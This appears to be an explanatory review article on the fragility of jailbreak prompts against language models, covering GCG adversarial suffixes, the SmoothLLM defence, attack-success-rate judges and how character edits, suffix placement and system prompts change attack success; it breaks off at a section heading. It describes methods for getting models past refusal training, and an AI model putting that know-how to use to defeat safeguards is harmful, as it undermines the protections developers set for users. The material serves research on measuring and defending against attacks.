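# How fragile successful jailbreak prompts are and what that fragility reveals about refusal

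## What are refusal, jailbreaks and fragility, and how are they measured?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this training teaches them to decline certain requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon, which researchers call refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Many jailbreaks are fragile, meaning that a prompt that has worked may fail if a few characters change, if someone tries it again, if the model is given different instructions, or if it is used on another model.

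### Tokens and temperature

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token; a rare word or a run of symbols takes several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer stretch of text, $H$ tokens long, is the product of the steps:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

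Refusals and harmful answers are both sequences of tokens, and for any prompt the model gives each some probability, however small. "The model refuses this" therefore means that a refusal is much more likely than a harmful answer. The opening of a response matters because each token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

Software generates a response by running the model to pick a next token, adding that token to the text, and repeating. The temperature setting controls how random each pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on another.

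### How developers train refusal

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one in two main ways, and many combine them. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, which makes those refusals more probable. A few hundred examples can have a visible effect. In preference optimisation, people or another model choose between two responses to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a separate model to score responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly.

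Models with only supervised training and models trained with RLHF can look alike on plain requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on a dataset with a few hundred safety examples, and it gave harmful responses to an average of 2.1% of the requests in five safety benchmarks. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, gave none. The gap was much wider under machine-optimised attacks, which succeeded sooner and more often against the models with only supervised training. The models also differed in how much safety data they were trained on, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Still, we can infer little about how a model will behave under attack from a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests.

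### Two kinds of jailbreak

A jailbreak method turns a harmful request $P$ into a new prompt $P'$, and the attempt succeeds if the model's response to $P'$ fulfils the original request. This is roughly the definition in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a library trains its chatbot never to give away how a novel ends. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses. One kind of attack keeps the question and adds a string to it, something like "lantern)} quorum ~~ Tuesday seven". This is an adversarial suffix, and to a person it means nothing. The other kind rewrites the question: the reader claims to be proofreading a study guide and asks the chatbot to check the summary of the last chapter. This is a natural-language jailbreak, and a human librarian might fall for it too. (Both examples are invented.)

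Some attacks combine the two types by wrapping a searched string in a hand-written template. Others leave the prompt alone and edit the model's weights to remove the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that influences whether it refuses. Those weight edits are not jailbreaks in the sense used here.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that most work on suffixes builds on. GCG fixes an opening $x^{\star}$ that accepts the request and restates it, then searches for the suffix that makes this opening most probable. This means minimising the loss $-\log p(x^{\star}\mid x)$, where $x$ is the whole prompt with its suffix. The idea is that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to answer. There are too many possible suffixes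 to try them all, so GCG uses gradients to estimate how replacing each token of the suffix would change the loss. The estimates are rough because tokens cannot change by small amounts, so GCG uses them only to propose replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the proposals, keeps the best one and repeats. The loss does not measure whether a suffix would still work after a typo.

Zou and colleagues (2023) reported that GCG, with a separate suffix for each request, succeeded on 56% of harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) also used a separate suffix for each request against that model and reported 3%. They attributed their lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter method of judging success.

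### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S_k$$

where $S_k$ is 1 if a judge marks request $k$ as answered and 0 if not. Meade and colleagues subtract the rate without the suffix, so that requests the model would have answered anyway do not count towards the attack. The formula is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty sits in the judge.

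The earliest judges matched keywords. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as an apology, and as a successful jailbreak otherwise. This method can mistake refusals for successful jailbreaks and successful jailbreaks for refusals. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that is asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and responds with a warning to keep detergent away from children. The response contains no stock refusal phrase, so the keyword judge records a successful jailbreak. The opposite error can occur with the list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which includes the word "unethical". If the library's chatbot replies "The gardener did it, though giving away endings is unethical", a keyword judge with that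 list records a refusal even though the chatbot revealed the ending. A model judge, a second language model instructed to decide whether the response fulfils the request, should get both cases right.

Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
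|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |

The keyword judge did much better in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), with about 80% agreement and 23% false positives. Differences between the test sets probably account for much of the gap. A third of the later set consists of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones, and a keyword judge marks any ordinary answer to those as a jailbreak.

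Model judges also make mistakes. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on other people's devices, and the judge accepted a response that opened with "Certainly" but then discussed how to investigate a compromised cryptocurrency wallet. Changing the judge model while keeping its instructions the same moved the ASR of one GCG-style attack from 6% to 88%. Studies also define success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known papers, some of which count any response that isn't a refusal, others a direct reply to the request, and others a breach of OpenAI's usage policy. *JailMeter*'s own standard is stricter than the absence of a refusal, because the response has to answer the original question completely and stay on topic.

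Judge errors do not simply cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. Take two models with the same true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one model, the measured ASR is 60%. If the figures on the other are 76% and 16%, it is 46%. One model now looks safer, and the whole difference comes from the judge.

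This can also happen within a single study of fragility. A model given a damaged suffix may refuse, but it may also ramble. If the judge mistakes rambling for compliance, the suffix will seem to still work. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that meaningless suffixes are especially likely to produce such confused responses.

### Four kinds of fragility

Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues examined, 20 assessed attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. A single ASR comes from one version of each prompt, in one context, on one model, and often from one try, and each of these can change.

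**Edits to the prompt.** A perturbation is a small change such as a replaced character, a missing token or a paraphrase. In the simplest model of fragility to such changes, a jailbreak suffix is k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. This idealisation ignores which characters change. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, uses this fragility by running the language model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt.

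A jailbreak prompt's reliability is how often it works again, unchanged, after it has worked once. Above temperature zero, reliability can be well below 100%, so a study's results depend heavily on how it counts tries. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, a number of tries that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published attack, the chance is 98%. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, fifty times each to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at a very high temperature, and their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model.

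That 83% figure should be read as an overestimate. Some of the requests were harmless, as the paper notes, including one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Repeated tries also make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successful jailbreaks, independently each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive in fifty refused tries.

Xu and colleagues propose a related measure, stability, which is the standard deviation of success rates. An attack that never works therefore scores as perfectly stable. In their experiment, they generated ten new prompts for each question, so the scores reflect both the fragility of each prompt and chance variation in the prompts the method generates.

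A jailbreak's success can depend on the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message in most deployed chatbots. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made jailbreaks for seven open models with no special system prompt, then replayed them unchanged, at temperature zero, after adding one that described a personality. For an attack that combines a template with a searched suffix, a conscientious personality raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the smaller Llama 2 chat model from 2% to 58%. That is an increase from one success to 29 on 50 test requests, too large to attribute to chance. For another combination of attack and model, the ASR fell from 54% to as low as 2%. No personality was safe or dangerous in general. Conscientiousness, for example, made almost no difference to the other two attacks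 on the smaller Llama 2 model. Ordinary role instructions had similar effects on the larger Llama 2 chat model, where "philosophy tutor" raised the ASR by 50 percentage points and "performance engineer" lowered it by 10.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreaks work better. This is surprising because the attacks had been fitted to one context, so any other context would be expected to weaken them. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded in any context. All seven models date from before 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to context.

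A jailbreak transfers when it works on a request or model it wasn't made for. Xu and colleagues measure transfer between models by dividing the attack success rate (ASR) on the new model by the ASR on the original, so a ratio near 1 means the jailbreak works about as often on both. Early results conflict. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made on small open models often worked on GPT-3.5, while Meade and colleagues could not get such suffixes to transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2 chat.

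### The puzzle

We can picture each possible prompt as a point, close to the prompts that differ from it by a few characters. If almost any small edit breaks a working suffix, then jailbreaks occupy tiny regions surrounded by prompts that the model refuses. That would seem to be good news about refusal training, because refusal would hold almost everywhere else.

However, if changing three characters turns an answered prompt into a refused one, then changing them back turns the refused prompt into an answered one. A fragile jailbreak therefore implies that the refusal next to it is fragile too. The two edits can differ in how hard they are to find, since a random typo may break a jailbreak suffix but finding a suffix that works may take a long search.

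Jailbreaks could be rare among the prompts near a given request and still include one very close to it, just as fractions take up no length on the number line but can be found as close as you like to any point. Random edits measure the share of nearby prompts that get through, but not the distance to the nearest one, which is what matters to an attacker with a search program. If training has mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, which is the idea behind the term shallow alignment, an attacker may need to shift very little to get past that training.

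## How many edits does it take to break a successful jailbreak?

A handful of character edits is usually enough to break a jailbreak suffix made with GCG. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, replacing two random characters of a suffix roughly halves the attack success rate (ASR), and replacing six cuts it to about a seventh of its original value. These figures come from a curve that two researchers fitted in 2025. Most discussion of the effect relies on a 2023 experiment whose write-up contradicts itself in places.

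### The SmoothLLM experiment

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used GCG to make a separate suffix for each harmful request in AdvBench, the set of requests that Zou and colleagues published with the attack. They targeted two open models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, a chatbot built from a Llama model. With the suffixes intact, the attack succeeded on 98% of the requests to Vicuna and about 51% of those to Llama 2.

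They then damaged 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the characters in each suffix, in three different ways. Here is what each does at 10% to the invented suffix from the library example, which has 33 characters:

| Edit | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | `lantern)} quorum ~~ Tuesday seven` |
| Insert | Adds random characters at random places | `lanKtern)} quor%um ~~ Tues4day seven` |
| Swap | Replaces randomly chosen characters with random ones | `lantKrn)} quo%um ~~ Tue4day seven` |
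| Patch | Replaces a run of neighbouring characters with random ones | `lantern)} qu%K4m ~~ Tuesday seven` |

Almost every kind and amount of damage at least halved the ASR. The largest drop was at 10% damage, where some edits reportedly pushed the ASR below 1%, though it is unclear which edits did so. Robey and colleagues name insert and patch edits in their main text but swap edits in the figure caption. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which has a chapter on the same work, keeps both statements. *smooth llm*, DebugML's blog post about the project, reports that insert and swap edits cut the ASR about tenfold, which would still leave it at about 10% on Vicuna.

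The word "patch" in the main text is probably a slip. Patches were clearly the weakest kind of edit in another of the paper's experiments, which also altered 10% of characters. They left the ASR on Vicuna at 39.8%, compared with 19.1% for inserts and 13.9% for swaps. On Llama 2, the figures were 11.0%, 2.8% and 3.1%.

These numbers also give reason to doubt the "below 1%" figure. They come from SmoothLLM, the defence the paper is named after, which takes a vote among the model's responses to its damaged copies of a prompt. A harmful response gets through only if more than half of the copies produce one. This experiment used two copies, so both had to work as jailbreaks. If both worked 13.9% of the time, a single copy must have worked at least that often. It is hard to see how similar damage could leave a single suffix working less than 1% of the time.

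The appendix suggests an explanation. It says Robey and colleagues made the figure on suffix damage by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies. If that is right, the bars reflect votes among copies and understate how often one damaged suffix still works. Elsewhere in the paper, the ASR under swap edits drops below 1% on both models once there are more than six copies, which fits this reading. Random damage clearly does break most GCG suffixes, but the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that the attack almost never works after 10% of the characters are changed.

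### Damage to the request

SmoothLLM damages the whole prompt, which is sensible for a defence because a defender cannot know where a suffix starts or whether there is one. But this damages the harmful request too, so the results do not measure only how fragile suffixes are. A model may fail to give a harmful answer because the request is too garbled to understand.

The edits can make a model much worse at answering ordinary questions. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense with two-choice questions, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 2 scored 76.7% on the unedited questions. When Robey and colleagues swapped 5% of the characters and used two copies, it scored 55.1%. Using twenty copies raised the score only to 64.3%. Patch edits did less harm, presumably because a patch leaves most of the words whole, and the model scored 70.3% with twenty copies.

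Garbled requests can also raise the measured ASR. Robey and colleagues scored GCG attacks with a keyword judge, which counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains no stock refusal phrase. When prompts were heavily damaged, the models often replied, without using such a phrase, that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols and not a valid question. Robey and colleagues say this is why, with four copies or fewer, damaging 20% of the characters sometimes led to a higher ASR than damaging less.

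So damage to the request can make a successful suffix look like a failure, and the judge can count a failed one as a success. Neither error seems large enough to explain the main effect. On JailbreakBench's requests, scored by its own judge, ten copies with 5% damage reduced the ASR of GCG on Vicuna from 58% to 1%. Still, an experiment on how fragile suffixes are should leave the request unchanged and ideally use a judge that recognises confusion.

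### From fragility to a guarantee

Breaking a suffix takes far less time than finding one. In the SmoothLLM experiments, GCG needed about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one suffix, while running Vicuna on ten damaged copies of the prompt took about four seconds. Robey and colleagues calculated how many copies a defender would need, and how much to damage them, to be confident of stopping an attack. Their calculation relied on a simple assumption about how suffixes fail.

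Let $S$ be a suffix that works, and let $S'$ be a damaged version of the same length. The Hamming distance $d_H(S,S')$ is the number of positions where the two differ. The suffix is k-unstable if

$$S' \text{ fails}\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k$$

With $k=5$, the jailbreak still works after any four character changes and fails after any five, regardless of their positions. Taken literally, this means that no other working suffix exists five or more characters away, which is unlikely because a search that starts from a different string can end at a different suffix. But the calculation only requires the rule to predict the effect of random changes correctly.

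Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ in the suffix and $r$ in the request, and the defence swaps $M$ characters chosen at random from the whole prompt. Some of these swaps land in the request and some in the suffix. Let $X$ be the number that land in the suffix. There are $\binom{m}{M}$ ways to choose the positions. To get exactly $i$ in the suffix, we choose $i$ of its $m_S$ positions and the remaining $M-i$ from the $r$ positions in the request, so

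$$\Pr[X=i]=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{r}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing a certain number of red balls from a bag without putting any back. (Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ as the first factor. That must be an error, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.)

A damaged copy fails as a jailbreak if at least $k$ swaps land in the suffix. The probability of this is

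$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\Pr[X=i]$$

The full version includes a small correction for swaps that replace a character with itself, which has a 1-in-100 chance of happening with the alphabet Robey and colleagues used. The numbers below omit this correction.

The last step is the vote. With $N$ copies, the defence works if at least half of them fail as jailbreaks, since a tie goes to the defender. In other words, the number of copies that still work, $j$, must be no more than half of $N$. If the copies fail independently, each with probability $\alpha$, the probability that the defence succeeds is

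$$\text{DSP}=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

The average prompt for Llama 2 in these experiments had 168 characters, with 95 in the suffix. Swapping 10% of them means 16 swaps. On average, $16\times95/168\approx9$ of these hit the suffix and the other 7 hit the request. With ten copies, the results for different values of $k$ are:

| $k$ | Chance that one copy fails as a jailbreak ($\alpha$) | Chance that the defence works |
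|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 99.3% |
| 9 | 61.7% | 86% |
| 10 | 40.9% | 39% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The defence goes from nearly perfect to nearly useless as $k$, the number of changes needed to break the suffix, rises from five to twelve. Most of the drop happens between $k=8$ and $k=10$, around the average of nine swaps that hit the suffix. Voting makes the drop steeper because the attack almost certainly fails when each copy has a fairly good chance of being broken, and almost certainly succeeds when that chance is fairly poor.

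Robey and colleagues plotted their guarantee for $k$ equal to 2, 5 and 8. At 10% damage and ten copies, all three are on the favourable side of the drop. But a defender doesn't know $k$ for a real prompt, and an attacker could look for suffixes with a higher $k$. Robey and colleagues tried a version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM, and it worked no better than the ordinary version. However, this tested only one search method, and the mathematics sets no upper limit on $k$.

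The formula also assumes that the seven swaps in the request don't weaken the attack. The guarantee is somewhat conservative, because those swaps will sometimes prevent a harmful answer on their own.

### A gradual decline

The k-unstable rule predicts a cliff: success up to $k-1$ changes and failure from $k$ onwards. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this by counting successes as they changed more and more characters. They took 500 harmful requests, attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and applied swaps and patches to the suffixes. They found a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out above zero. For GCG suffixes and swaps on Llama 2, they fitted

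$$\text{ASR}(k)=0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

where $k$ is now simply the number of characters changed. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.993. The second term is the floor: however many characters change, the curve never falls below 1.3%.

With no changes, $e^0=1$ and the ASR is $0.292+0.013$, or 30.5%. With one change, $e^{-0.376}$ is about 0.687, which gives $0.201+0.013$, or 21.3%. So changing a single random character defeats nearly a third of the attacks that would have succeeded. With six changes, the exponential is 0.105 and the ASR is 4.4%. Each further change removes about 31% of the ASR remaining above the 1.3% floor.

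For patches on the same model, the fitted curve is $0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.043$, which falls much more slowly.

| Characters changed | ASR with swaps | ASR with patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

In these curves, two scattered changes lower the ASR by about the same proportion as nine adjacent ones. This is further reason to think Robey and colleagues meant swaps, not patches, when they reported an ASR below 1%. Even swaps don't get that low here, since ten of them, about a tenth of a typical suffix, leave the ASR at 2%.

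The left-hand end of the curves is less reliable. Zero swaps and a zero-character patch both leave the prompt intact, so the two curves should start at the same height, but they start almost ten percentage points apart. Both also start well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. The shape of the decline is better supported than the exact starting point, and the claim that the first change defeats nearly a third of successful attacks depends on that starting point.

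The k-unstable rule is therefore wrong on both sides of its threshold. It counts every suffix with fewer changes as a success, although one or two changes break many suffixes, and it counts every suffix with more changes as a failure, although a few keep working.

### Critical characters or a mixture of suffixes?

Why an exponential? Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a small number of critical characters. Changing one of these breaks the jailbreak, while changing any of the others does little. If each random change has a probability $p$ of hitting a critical character, the chance that $i$ changes all miss is

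$$(1-p)^i=e^{-bi},\qquad b=-\ln(1-p)$$

This is the exponential part of the fitted curve. The idea explains the main pattern, but two estimates of $p$ disagree. The fitted value of $b=0.376$ gives a $p$ of 31%, or about 30 critical characters in a suffix of 95, while the patch curve implies only 11% for the same attack on the same model. The estimates most likely differ because neighbouring characters are not independent. If the critical ones are clustered, a patch will tend to hit several at once or none.

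Each point on the curve is an average over many suffixes, so every suffix could also have a cliff, but at a different place. If one broke at the first change, another at the third, and another at the fifteenth, the average would still decline smoothly. With the right mix of thresholds, it would be exactly exponential. A smooth average is therefore good evidence against one value of $k$ for all suffixes, but little evidence about whether any particular suffix has a cliff.

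Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making many copies of one suffix and changing the same number of characters in each copy, but choosing different characters each time. If the suffix has a cliff, the copies should all work or all fail. If it has critical characters, some copies should work and others fail, depending on which characters changed.

The difference matters for the replacement guarantee that Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose. They call a suffix $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if

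$$\Pr[\text{jailbreak succeeds}\mid d_H(S,S')\ge k]\le\varepsilon$$

In words, once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the chance that it still works is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ removes the lucky survivors that the old rule ignored. The chance that one damaged copy fails is then at least

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\Pr[X=i]$$

The inequality is cautious because it leaves out cases where the attack fails on a copy with fewer than $k$ changes. In the worked example, a company accepts a 5% chance that a damaged suffix still works. The swap curve for Llama 2 drops below 5% at $k=5.49$, so the company sets $k=6$. For the 168-character prompt above, with 16 swaps, at least six land in the suffix 97% of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 gives an $\alpha$ of at least 92%, and a vote among ten copies then stops the attack more than 99.9% of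 the time.

But the vote only helps this much if every suffix has about the same 5% chance of surviving each round of damage. Instead, one suffix in twenty might survive almost any damage while the rest never do. Nearly all damaged copies of that suffix would work, so a vote among even a thousand of them would not help. The defence would stop about 95% of attacks, but an attacker could reuse the suffixes that got through. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define $\varepsilon$ for a single suffix but estimate it from an average over many, so their data don't show which case applies.

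The floor of the curve has the same ambiguity. It could come from unusually sturdy suffixes, requests the model would have answered anyway, or mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly marks 1.3% of refusals as jailbreaks would produce a 1.3% floor on its own. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor's height depends partly on how their jailbreak detection method handles each model's responses.

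They warn that their fits, which come from two small models from 2023, may not carry over to other models or attacks. They also tested PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. Its success rate generally fell more slowly as the number of edits grew and leveled off higher.

### Characters and tokens

All these experiments count characters, but the model receives tokens, which a program called a tokeniser takes from a fixed list. "Tuesday" may well be a single token. "Tue4day" isn't on any tokeniser's list, so it has to be built from smaller pieces, perhaps "Tue", "4" and "day". Changing one character would then replace one token with three and move every later token two places along.

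Changing a character at the edge of a word can affect the tokens on both sides of it. Many tokenisers treat a space as part of the word that follows, so replacing the space between "Tuesday" and "seven" with a letter could alter how the tokeniser splits both words. But swapping one isolated symbol for another may change only one token.

This matters because GCG searches over tokens and chooses each one for its effect in combination with all the others, so a typo can disrupt several tokens that the search tuned together. Changing 10% of the characters can therefore change a much larger share of the tokens. Suppose a 95-character suffix consists of 19 five-character tokens. Nine scattered swaps will change seven or eight of them on average, or about 40%, while a patch of nine adjacent characters will change only two or three.

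That may be the main reason patches are weaker than swaps. In this example, scattered changes reach about three times as many tokens as adjacent ones, and the fitted swap curve falls a little more than three times as fast as the patch curve. The close match is partly luck, since real tokens vary in length. But it suggests that some of the apparent extreme sensitivity comes from how tokenisers work, which make a random typo in a suffix a bigger change than it looks. Later experiments have replaced one token with another, which is a cleaner test of how sensitive the model itself is.

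### Moving the string

An edit can also move the string without changing any of its tokens. GCG normally puts its string after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (*Beyond Suffixes*, 2026) made some strings to go after the request and others to go before it, then tested each in both positions. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-4 as the judge.

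On Vicuna, strings made to go before the request succeeded for 83% of requests when placed there, and for 99% when a success in either position counted. So for 16 of the 100 requests, a string failed when placed before the request but succeeded when placed after it. Counting both positions also raised the success rate of strings made to go after the request from 91% to 97%. The gains on other models were mostly smaller. On Llama 2, both kinds of string gained one percentage point. On Mistral, strings made to go before the request rose from 71% to 80%, while those made to go after it stayed at 94%.

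Trying a second placement can only raise these figures, because it adds another chance to succeed. The figures show that moving a string can make a failed attack work, but not how many working attacks the move would break, which we would need to know to compare moving a string with damaging it.

Counting success in either position, before or after the request, raised success rates most when Eddoubi and colleagues tried strings on a model other than the one used to make them. Strings made on Llama 2 to go after the request worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in that position, and for 73% when either position counted. For strings from the other three models that were also made to go after the request, counting both positions raised the success rate on Vicuna by 36 to 44 percentage points. Strings made to go before the request worked on Vicuna for 48% to 54% of requests, depending on which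 of the four other models they came from.

Strings from four different models work almost equally well on Vicuna. It seems more likely that Vicuna refuses less when a request follows almost any nonsense than that all four models produced strings that happen to suit it. Putting random tokens before the requests would test this. If so, some of these successes depend little on the exact characters the search found, and changing a few characters should matter much less than it does for an ordinary suffix.

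Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings have different characters, is a poor guide to how different two prompts are to a model. Moving a string from the end of a prompt to the beginning changes the character at nearly every position, although the request stays the same and the tokens are nearly the same. On Vicuna, this move can turn a refusal into an answer. Two prompts that differ by one character can also produce opposite responses.

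## Does the fragility belong to the model or to the search?

Much of the fragility probably has little to do with refusal. GCG can find meaningless prompts that make a model write a particular harmless sentence, and those prompts also break after one or two changes. It is less clear whether the fragility comes from the models or from the way GCG searches, because sturdier suffixes may exist that its search misses.

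### Stopping at the edge

A jailbreak search that stops at its first success will probably end near the edge of the region of prompts that work. A small random change to the prompt will then often bring the refusal back, whether that region is small or large. The prompt's fragility therefore doesn't show how large the region is.

A search that stops at its first working suffix raises the same problem. That suffix may sit at the edge of a large region of working suffixes, and a random edit may break it only because the search stopped there.

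Some attacks on image classifiers alter an image slightly until it is mislabeled, then deliberately stop just past the point where the label flips. *PGD-Imp* (2024) describes a method that does this to keep the changes hard to see. We expect random noise to undo many of these attacks, even if the region of mislabeled images beyond that point is large.

Accounts of GCG differ on when it stops. According to *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), the original version stops when it finds a working suffix or after 500 steps. Liao and Sun (2024) say in *AmpleGCG* that it runs to its last step and then keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Robey and colleagues report 500 steps for the suffixes they damaged, which suggests that most of those searches continued well past their first success.

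But running GCG longer doesn't guarantee a sturdier suffix, because its loss doesn't measure whether similar strings would also work. A long search could therefore end on a suffix whose loss is very low but rises sharply after any change.

The SmoothLLM experiments include a rough check on whether suffixes are fragile because the search stops early. For 100 requests on each model, Robey and colleagues saved the suffix every 50 steps and ran their defence against each saved version. Longer searches succeeded more often against the undefended models, but with enough damaged copies the defence still cut success to near zero. If early stopping were the main cause of fragility, the later suffixes should have held up better. The check is rough because some requests take much longer to jailbreak than others, so even the later versions include suffixes that had only just started to work. A cleaner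 experiment would save the first working suffix for each request, continue the search for several hundred steps, and damage both versions the same way.

### Prompts for harmless text

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to write entire 20-token prompts, containing no request, that would make a model output a particular sentence. They chose 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. They searched for a prompt for every target on each of four models, running each search for 1,000 steps. A prompt counted as successful only if the model's output at temperature zero contained the exact target.

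| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

They then randomly altered each successful prompt five times. On the 7-billion-parameter models, removing or replacing a single token stopped over 70% of the prompts from working, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. Shuffling tokens was slightly less disruptive, but shuffling four still stopped over 95%. These edits acted on whole tokens, so the way a tokeniser splits a misspelt word can't explain the result.

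One of the targets was a sentence about a footballer who played as a forward. Refusal training doesn't teach a model to avoid sentences like that, so if a prompt that elicits it breaks easily, refusal is not the reason.

Cherepanova and Zou pooled the harmful and harmless targets when they measured fragility, so we can't compare the two directly. But we can work out how fragile the prompts for harmless text must have been at a minimum. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the success rates imply about 288 working prompts, of which 110, or 38%, had harmful targets. Suppose that all 110 broke after one change. For 70% of all the prompts to break, the share of the harmless ones that broke would have to be at least

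$$\frac{0.70-0.38}{0.62}\approx 52\%$$

For two changes, the same calculation gives 84%. The results for the smaller Vicuna model are almost identical. So prompts for harmless text are fragile whatever the split, assuming that Cherepanova and Zou damaged every prompt that worked.

Splitting the existing results by type of target would show whether GCG prompts for harmful text break more easily than those for harmless text. If they do, the difference might reflect refusal training. If both kinds are equally fragile, then fragility is a general feature of GCG prompts, and measuring it reveals little about refusal.

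The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect, though, because we should expect gibberish prompts to be more fragile. A gibberish prompt has to specify a whole sentence, and on average only about two of its 20 tokens appear in that sentence. A jailbreak suffix follows a request in plain words, so it only has to get the model to answer, and a judge will accept many different answers. The exact-match rule adds to the measured fragility by counting near misses as failures. On undamaged prompts, testing for similar meaning instead raised the smaller Vicuna model's success on Wikipedia sentences from 66% to 80%.

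On all four models, the harmful strings were the easiest to elicit. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't extend to prompts so unlike normal text. However, the harmful strings were more predictable than the headlines and emails, and GCG does better with predictable targets: it almost never elicited random strings of tokens. So refusal training may have made the harmful strings somewhat harder to elicit, even though they were still the easiest.

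Another of their experiments shows that training a model against particular content can make that content harder to elicit. They tried to elicit 60 sentences about Harry Potter from the smaller Llama 2 model and from a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. GCG succeeded on 66% of the sentences with the original model and 36% with the altered one. A similar comparison for refusal would need the same model with and without its safety training.

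### How many working suffixes are there?

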